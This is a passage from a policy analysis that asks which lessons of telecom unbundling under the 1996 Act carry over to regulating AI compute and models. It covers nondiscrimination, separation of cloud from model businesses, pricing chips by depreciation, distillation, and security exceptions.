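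No company in these cases had to lease part of its network to a competitor. Ramzanali asked Congress to consider a nondiscrimination rule for all model providers, regardless of which is ahead, and conceded that the telecom lessons are "far from perfect analogs".

Congress considered but did not pass a broader rule, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but only after federal antitrust agencies had designated the platform.

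### Equal access to compute

When chips are scarce, a cloud company can harm a customer by making it wait for them, even if its price stays the same. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, examines the deals that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, the cloud companies gained equity, revenue-sharing rights, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

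Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FTC staff report's finding that one cloud company gave its partner, a large AI developer, priority over a startup for access to leading chips. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and one case cannot show how common the practice is. But the cloud company's conduct closely resembles the complaint in *Trinko* that Verizon filled its rivals' orders badly, and a published price list would not have prevented that conduct.

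*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) had already set out a draft bill to address the problem in the cloud market, about two-thirds of which is held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The bill would forbid cloud companies from favouring affiliates when supply is limited, and would require them to charge similarly situated customers the same published prices. It would also ban volume discounts, free trials and cloud credits. This is stricter than the model proposal, which would allow reasonable discounts. Large AI developers would lose their bulk discounts and startups would lose free credits, so the bill could raise costs for some of the companies it is meant to protect.

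Some writers want equal-access rules at several layers of the AI stack. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would consider such rules for cloud companies, foundation models and, while chips remain scarce, chip designers and manufacturers. They favour rules set in advance because antitrust cases are slow and deal with one company at a time.

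Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the FCC, draws directly on the 1996 Act in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He thinks competition is squeezing profits on models, so their owners will move into applications and may use control of the lower layers to keep others out. He proposes that an independent expert agency first make sure companies offer essential inputs on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms", subject to safety and national security. These inputs include compute, models and the means of reaching users, such as default settings. The agency would then oversee the effects of AI through safety audits, consumer protection, civil rights law and antitrust enforcement.

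Wheeler insists on this order because, he argues, nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This argument conflates commercial access with access for inspection. A developer can sell API access to every company that asks and still hide its training methods from auditors, and a government can give inspectors a right of entry without making the developer sell to anyone. Competition alone is therefore a better justification for Wheeler's first step. He borrows the 1996 Act's focus on bottlenecks and its reliance on an expert agency, but proposes no rule on prices.

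### Interoperability and portability

Ramzanali's cloud bill includes close counterparts to the 1996 Act's duties to connect networks and transfer telephone numbers. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and because each company has its own tools, a customer that leaves may spend weeks or months rewriting software. The bill would ban the exit charges and require companies to transfer data without undue delay. It would also require them to connect with rival clouds for the product categories that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists each year.

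The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and abolishes switching charges from January 2027. The US House version of the ACCESS Act of 2021 would probably have required cloud services to provide portability and interoperability, but it did not pass.

For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that an application built on one developer's model could easily send its requests to another's. They also raise the more demanding possibility of compulsory federated learning, in which competitors would have to train a shared model while each kept its data on its own machines. All of them would then benefit from what the model learned from any one company's users. This is closer to unbundling than a common API is, since a company would have to share an advantage it had built up.

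### A duty to sell at a regulated price

A developer can comply with a nondiscrimination duty and still create a margin squeeze that leaves rivals unable to compete. Suppose running its model costs the developer $4 a month per user, and it charges every application $10, including its own. Each application has another $3 in costs. If the developer sells its own application for $12, that application loses $1 a month per user on paper, but the company as a whole makes $5, because the $10 is only a transfer between two of its divisions. An equally efficient rival has to charge at least $13 to cover its costs.

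American antitrust law offers little protection against a price squeeze, in which a company charges its rivals high wholesale prices while keeping its own retail price low. Narechania and Sitaraman describe *linkLine* (2009), in which internet providers accused AT&T of doing this with broadband. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them. To stop a squeeze, a regulator would have to control the wholesale price, compare it with the retail price, or separate the wholesale and retail businesses.

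The AI proposals stop short of price control. Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators have sometimes combined equal access with rate setting, but for cloud computing they ask only for uniform, public prices. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mentions "fair pricing" as a possible aim of licensing but doesn't define the term. Ramzanali and Rajan quote a 2025 magazine article by Matt Huber and Holly Buck, who would require large AI systems to provide "reasonable rates and access". That is traditional utility regulation and could mean the kind of rate proceeding that Congress ruled out for unbundled elements.

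European campaigners prefer a formula familiar from patent licensing. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a policy brief by von Thun and Colville from the Open Markets Institute, calls for a duty on cloud companies to give "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" access. The word "reasonable" allows a regulator or court to reject an excessive price, but it does not specify how to calculate a proper one. TELRIC, the US pricing method for unbundled local loops, did specify this, though it left state commissions wide discretion.

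### Separating the layers

Narechania and Sitaraman think separation works better than a nondiscrimination rule because it is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden line of business, whereas companies can hide discrimination in waiting times and technical details. Customers may also be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications, but leave chips and cloud together for now because combining them may have benefits.

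Ramzanali's cloud bill would require this separation within 12 months. A company that sells basic cloud services to the public could no longer own a business that sells AI models, AI applications or finished software. Alphabet, for example, would have to choose between Google Cloud and Gemini. The ban also covers stakes that give a cloud company influence over strategy or access to sensitive information, which could include investments in independent AI developers. The separated businesses could not share directors or staff. Companies that build data centres only for their own use, as Meta does, would be exempt and could keep combining compute with models.

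The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also wants Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, published in May 2025, combines divestment with a dedicated regulator, compulsory interoperability and nondiscriminatory access for everyone. For Europe, Von Thun and Colville would accept functional separation, the remedy Ofcom used with Openreach, as an alternative to a full break-up.

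These plans go further than unbundling, which did not break up the Bell companies or stop them from selling to the public. But separation alone does not set the price of compute. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that an independent cloud company could still overcharge or favour some customers, so they would combine separation with equal-access rules.

### Public compute

A government can also provide the scarce input itself. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing, a service at a set price that would compete with private clouds and give researchers and startups an alternative. They mention a supercomputer that Japan was planning for AI companies, and the National AI Research Resource, an American program to give researchers computing power and data. They worry that the American program could end up spending public money on the big commercial clouds, strengthening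 the companies it was meant to offer an alternative to.

The Open Markets Institute proposes a smaller role for public compute. It would handle sensitive government data and serve users the market serves badly, while private companies would provide most compute. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, considers nationalising the supply of compute if milder rules fail. The 1996 Act had no counterpart to these proposals and relied entirely on private entrants.

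### What courts and regulators have ordered

The access duties that authorities have imposed cover search data, phone software and messaging. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025 for Google's illegal monopoly in search. Google must share some of its search index and user-interaction data with "qualified competitors" and supply them with search results and search advertisements (syndication), but it does not have to sell its Chrome browser. To qualify, a company must show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising, meet data security standards, and pose no risk to national security. An AI company that builds a search product can therefore apply. Syndication is on ordinary commercial terms, so this part of the order resembles resale more than unbundling at TELRIC prices. Google appealed in January 2026.

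On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued two binding decisions under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that regulates the largest online platforms. One gives Google until June 2027 to open features of its Android phone software to rival AI assistants on equal terms with Gemini (Gizchina, *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant*, 2026). The order covers 11 features, according to Sweezy's *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* (2026). This is a nondiscrimination duty like the one in *Carterfone*, because it lets other companies attach their products to Google's system.

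The other decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors by the end of 2026. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Google wanted to remove more than 90 percent of the unique queries from the data, but lost. The Digital Markets Act requires only fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and the Commission turned that into a price rule. The FCC did much the same in 1996, when it turned "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" into TELRIC. A proposal for AI that begins with fair terms could also lead to a price rule.

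Search data is also much easier to share than a telephone line or a chip, because Google can give a rival a copy and keep using the original. Most of the cost of supplying it comes from preparing and sending the data, so a cost-based price can be set without deciding who pays for the next data centre.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. Both authorities relied on ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. The Commission began investigating in November 2025 whether the Act should apply to two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Von Thun and Colville want the Commission to speed up those designations and investigate Google's cloud. They also want the Act amended, because they think its current obligations do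 not fully cover anticompetitive practices in the cloud.

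## Which lessons of unbundling carry over to AI?

Veterans of the 1996 Act draw different lessons from it for AI. Distinguishing leasing from milder access duties resolves part of their disagreement. The rest depends on facts about chips and models, which differ from copper loops in how easily rivals can build their own, how fast they lose value, and what a customer can learn by using them.

### How people who know both fields read the record

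Nuechterlein and Shelanski would make technology companies share assets "only in very limited circumstances". Their main complaint about the 1996 rules is that entrants could profit from leased lines without innovating. They cite Justice Breyer's distinction between what is essential to competition and what is merely advantageous to one competitor, and think the FCC required sharing well beyond what was essential. Their argument concerns proposals for sharing platform data, such as one that would make every company with more than a tenth of a market open some of its data to competitors, and it applies to compute and models only by analogy.

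The volume by Jamison and colleagues includes both sides. Reed Hundt defends the FCC's sharing and pricing rules as necessary to start competition. Mark Jamison and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, call them the least successful part of the Act. Thierer counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in just three of the FCC's orders on the subject. In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board*, the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's test for deciding what entrants could lease, though Hundt writes that the Court vindicated the FCC.

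Hundt is less keen on compulsory leasing than his side of the argument suggests. As FCC chair, he overrode a California rule that would have made mobile companies sell service to resellers, because setting the resale price would have indirectly regulated retail prices. On AI, he warns against acting too early on apparent bottlenecks in data centres, though he wants the government to watch for consolidation that stifles new firms.

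Before 1996 the FCC required telephone companies to carry data services over open lines, and Jamison thinks this unintentionally helped the early web grow. Hundt, who was at the FCC, similarly recalls that the agency assured internet companies they could use local telephone lines without paying the Bell companies, and that as many as 5,000 small access providers sprang up. So a supporter and a critic of unbundling both see good results from a rule that kept the network's owner from blocking businesses that relied on it. They disagree about requiring the owner to lease parts of the network at a regulated price.

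David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, reaches much the same conclusion in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* (2024). He relies on *Carterfone*, the 1968 decision that opened the telephone network to other companies' equipment. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. The break-up of AT&T then made the largest buyers, the local Bell companies, less dependent on it. They bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm in 1982 and 58 percent four years later.

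Lawrence worries that foundation model developers could use restrictive licences to control applications, as AT&T controlled telephones. He suggests that standard interfaces might prevent this. But he attributes the regular upgrades that telephone customers enjoyed to competition between networks rather than to shared facilities.

### Can rivals build their own?

Compulsory leasing makes most sense for something that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate, such as the telephone wires on a suburban street. Several companies already sell compute, though three of them are very large. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 75 percent of the public cloud market and almost all new AI projects on public clouds, according to *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025).

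Meyers and Bourreau nevertheless find competition healthy on the whole. AI developers can also buy their own chips, rent space in a shared data centre or use specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, and many use several providers. Cloud companies have made entry easier, because developers that train models only occasionally can rent chips when they need them. They also expect smaller clouds to gain as spending shifts from training models to running them, which needs less concentrated computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecom regulators supported their project.

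However, winning almost every new project suggests strength, not weakness, and keeping up has become more expensive since. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Rivals can therefore duplicate compute, but only a handful can do so at the largest scale.

That makes mobile telephony a closer comparison than the local loop. It too needed billions of dollars of investment and ended up with a few networks. Hazlett (2006), in *Rivalrous telecommunications networks with and without mandatory sharing*, reports that mobile prices fell from 57 to 12 cents a minute between 1993 and 2002 as new networks entered. Resellers such as TracFone and Virgin Mobile later flourished, although no federal rule required network owners to supply them, because the owners wanted the traffic.

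Regulators actively shaped the mobile market. Hundt's FCC designed its spectrum auctions to produce at least five winners in every market, and it limited how much spectrum any one company could buy. It later set the price mobile companies paid to complete calls on landlines at about a tenth of a cent a minute. The mobile record therefore supports rules that keep several owners in business, as well as scepticism about compulsory resale.

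Models are easier to duplicate than data centres, and several developers already compete to sell API access. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones by some months. An application company that finds an open-weight model good enough doesn't need to lease access, and the supplier can't take the model back once the company has downloaded it. A coding tool whose users want the best model available may still fail if its model is some months behind. In Breyer's terms, the leading models look advantageous to most applications and essential to a few.

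Ideas can also substitute for some compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. An entrant with good ideas might therefore catch up without the largest cluster of chips. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company without it may find fewer of the ideas that would reduce its need for compute.

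### Who goes without?

When a household switched to an entrant, the incumbent no longer needed that household's loop, so leasing it out took nothing from any other customer. But a chip rented to one developer is unavailable to everyone else until the lease ends.

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, uses 40,000 of them for its own models, and receives requests from other developers for 120,000. Even if it gave up all its own work, it would be 20,000 short. A right of access is then meaningless without a rationing rule, and each of the obvious rules has a flaw:

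- Under proportional shares, a developer gains by asking for twice what it needs.
- "First come, first served", the old telegraph rule, rewards whoever can afford to book years ahead.
- An auction gives the chips to the developers willing to pay most, which are often the largest, and it abandons the cost-based price.

The regulator would also have to decide whether the owner's models must wait in the same queue as everyone else's. A low price makes the shortage worse, because more developers ask for chips and the owner has less reason to buy them.

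Telecom regulators faced this kind of shortage with spectrum rather than loops. They auctioned spectrum licenses and limited how much each buyer could acquire. A similar limit might suit compute better than a price rule, because it stops one company from taking everything but doesn't hold down what the owner earns. However, unlike the fixed supply of spectrum, the supply of chips grows if someone expects to profit from adding to it.

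Access to a model is subject to the same limit. Copying a model costs little, but generating each answer uses chip capacity. Anthropic cited a capacity shortage as its reason for cutting off Windsurf.

### What is the right price for a chip?

The TELRIC price of a chip, which is based on today's replacement cost, depends heavily on depreciation. An illustrative chip might cost $30,000, last five years and run 70 percent of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. At 10 percent interest, the level payment is $7,914 a year, or $1.29 per hour of use. This covers only the chip, not electricity, buildings or staff.

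If a year later an equally powerful chip costs $18,000, the same method gives $0.77 an hour, even though the owner paid $30,000 for its chip. A regulator could instead charge customers in the first year for the expected $12,000 fall in value plus $3,000 of interest, or $2.45 an hour. The table assumes that the cost of an equal chip keeps falling by 40 percent a year.

| Year | Cost of an equal chip | Level charge, recalculated yearly | Fall in value plus interest |
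|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $1.29 an hour | $2.45 an hour |
| 2 | $18,000 | $0.77 | $1.47 |
| 3 | $10,800 | $0.46 | $0.88 |
| 4 | $6,480 | $0.28 | $0.53 |
| 5 | $3,888 | $0.17 | $0.32 |

Under the level charge, the owner's receipts over five years have a present value of about $15,060, half of what the chip cost. Under the other rule they have a present value of about $28,550, and the chip's remaining resale value covers the rest of its cost. The owner therefore bears the whole decline in prices under the level charge, whereas the other rule passes the expected decline to customers.

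Neither removes the risk of a bad forecast. If an equivalent chip costs only $12,000 after the first year, an owner who charged $2.45 has lost another $6,000. If it costs $24,000, customers have overpaid by $6,000. A five-year contract at $1.29 would put all the risk on the customer, but entrants who leased loops made no such commitment and could hand them back.

The Supreme Court answered the Bell companies by saying that state commissions could adjust depreciation. That answer was easier to accept for copper, which changes slowly, than it would be for chips, where the adjustment nearly doubles the first year's price.

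Compute has one advantage over the loop, which is that cloud companies already rent out chips by the hour, so a regulator could use the market price instead of calculating one. But if the market price is good enough to copy, a regulated price adds little.

Models are harder to price than telephone lines. Serving one more customer costs little, and most of the expense is in training the model and in failed experiments. A price based only on the cost of running the model would never cover the cost of developing its successor. Regulators would also have little time to set a better price. Lawrence notes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone companies upgraded their network technology once or twice a decade.

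### A phone jack or an unbundled element?

Access rules are easier to enforce when everyone can see where the owner's facility ends and the customer's begins. Hazlett reports that the economist Gerald Faulhaber, looking at earlier attempts to open telephone markets, concluded that the modular phone jack worked because it marked a simple, natural border. The network stopped at the wall, and anyone could make a device to plug into it. Faulhaber considered the borders in the unbundling rules complex and artificial, and didn't expect them to succeed.

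A model API looks more like the jack. Developers already publish instructions for using it, and a customer can build on it without knowing how the model works. The Supreme Court observed in *Trinko* that unbundled elements lay deep inside the telephone network, and that companies had to design new systems to let rivals reach them. Developers don't have to design such systems to sell API access.

The resemblance ends once the customer is connected. A telephone plugged into the wall worked the same way from year to year, whereas a developer can change its model's answers, speed and usage limits overnight. An application built for one model may also work badly with a rival's, even if both models accept requests in the same format. A standard interface of the sort Lawrence has in mind would make switching cheaper, but disputes about quality would remain.

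Some proposals would give rivals access inside the model, through a right to its trained parameters or a right to fine-tune it (train it further on a customer's own data). This would be closer to unbundling, but a regulator would have to specify which version a rival gets, in what form and with which supporting software. Compute falls somewhere in between. Renting a single chip is simple, but training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so their networking and software matter as much as their number.

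### Copying and security

A customer of an AI model can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, whereas an entrant that leased a telephone loop could not use it to make another loop. Meyers and Bourreau credit distillation with part of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success in building a strong model cheaply.

Supporters of the stepping-stone theory might welcome this, since here the entrant does use access to build its own facility. The developer that paid for the original has reason to object, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. People disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cites an American official who sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with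 Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

A mandate would therefore have to say whether a developer may refuse customers who want to copy its model. If the developer had no right to refuse them, it would have to help train its own replacements at a regulated price. But a broad right to refuse could let it shut out almost any serious competitor, because a company that tests a model heavily or builds a rival product may look much like one that is distilling it.

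Security raises a similar difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, supplied its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An access law with no security exception would have forced a general release. The European loop regulation let operators refuse access to protect the integrity of the network, but leasing out a loop could not give someone a new means of attacking others.

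Telephone history also shows how an owner can abuse such an exception. AT&T long argued that other companies' devices endangered its network. Jamison and colleagues recall that the FCC supported AT&T's ban on the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, until a court ruled against the ban in 1956 after nearly eight years of litigation. When the *Carterfone* decision opened the network further, AT&T required customers to attach protective couplers, which it then made expensive and hard to get.

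An AI developer could likewise say its best model is too dangerous to share with competitors while using it in its own products. A regulator could test the claim by checking whether the developer's own businesses follow the same restriction, and whether the restriction ends once safeguards are ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use in June 2026, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A two-month delay is easier to defend than an indefinite one, but it could still hurt the developer's competitors.

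Lawrence is more optimistic that open markets and security can coexist. He points out that America's three main mobile networks together handle thousands of law enforcement requests a day, so having several providers has not prevented cooperation. The comparison is useful for tracing customers who misuse a model, but less so for deciding who should have a dangerous model to begin with, because a wiretap order usually concerns someone the police already suspect.

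### Competition policy and subsidies in the AI supply chain

Even when an application company has access to a model, competition may not benefit its customers in the usual way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses a market in which one developer sells model access to two competing firms. Each firm pays to fine-tune the model on its own data to improve its product, then pays for every use.

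They find that policies to increase price competition between the two firms, such as making prices easier to compare, help consumers only when compute or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices reduce the profit each firm earns from a better product, so it does less fine-tuning and quality falls. Subsidies for compute help consumers only when compute or data preparation is cheap. Policies to increase competition on quality, such as action against false claims about AI products, always help consumers in the model, but they reduce the two firms' profits and raise the developer's. So as computing gets cheaper, the case for subsidies can strengthen while the case for encouraging price competition weakens.

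Qian and colleagues do not test an access mandate, but their equations show one way around a partial price cap. If each firm's customers ignore the other firm, the amount of data it uses for fine-tuning is

$$V=\frac{1+\alpha-p_I-2p_F}{4c_V-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the quality of the original model, $p_I$ the price per use, $p_F$ the fine-tuning price and $c_V$ the cost of preparing data. Set $\alpha$ and $c_V$ to 1, $p_I$ to 0.8 and $p_F$ to 0.2, and $V$ is 0.27. A regulator who cuts the price per use to 0.5 raises $V$ to 0.37. If the developer responds by raising the fine-tuning price to 0.35, $V$ returns to 0.27. The firm still earns more on each sale, but its product is no better than before.

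These results depend on strong simplifications. Demand is linear, the developer has no competitors, and answering a customer's request costs it nothing, although running AI models takes many chips. The analysis represents more competition as buyers responding more strongly to differences between the same two firms, so it cannot show what would happen if an access rule brought in a third. It also treats the quality of the original AI model as fixed. If a regulator held down the developer's prices, the developer might spend less on its next model, as European telephone incumbents apparently did on their networks, and consumers could lose more from that than they gained from cheaper access.
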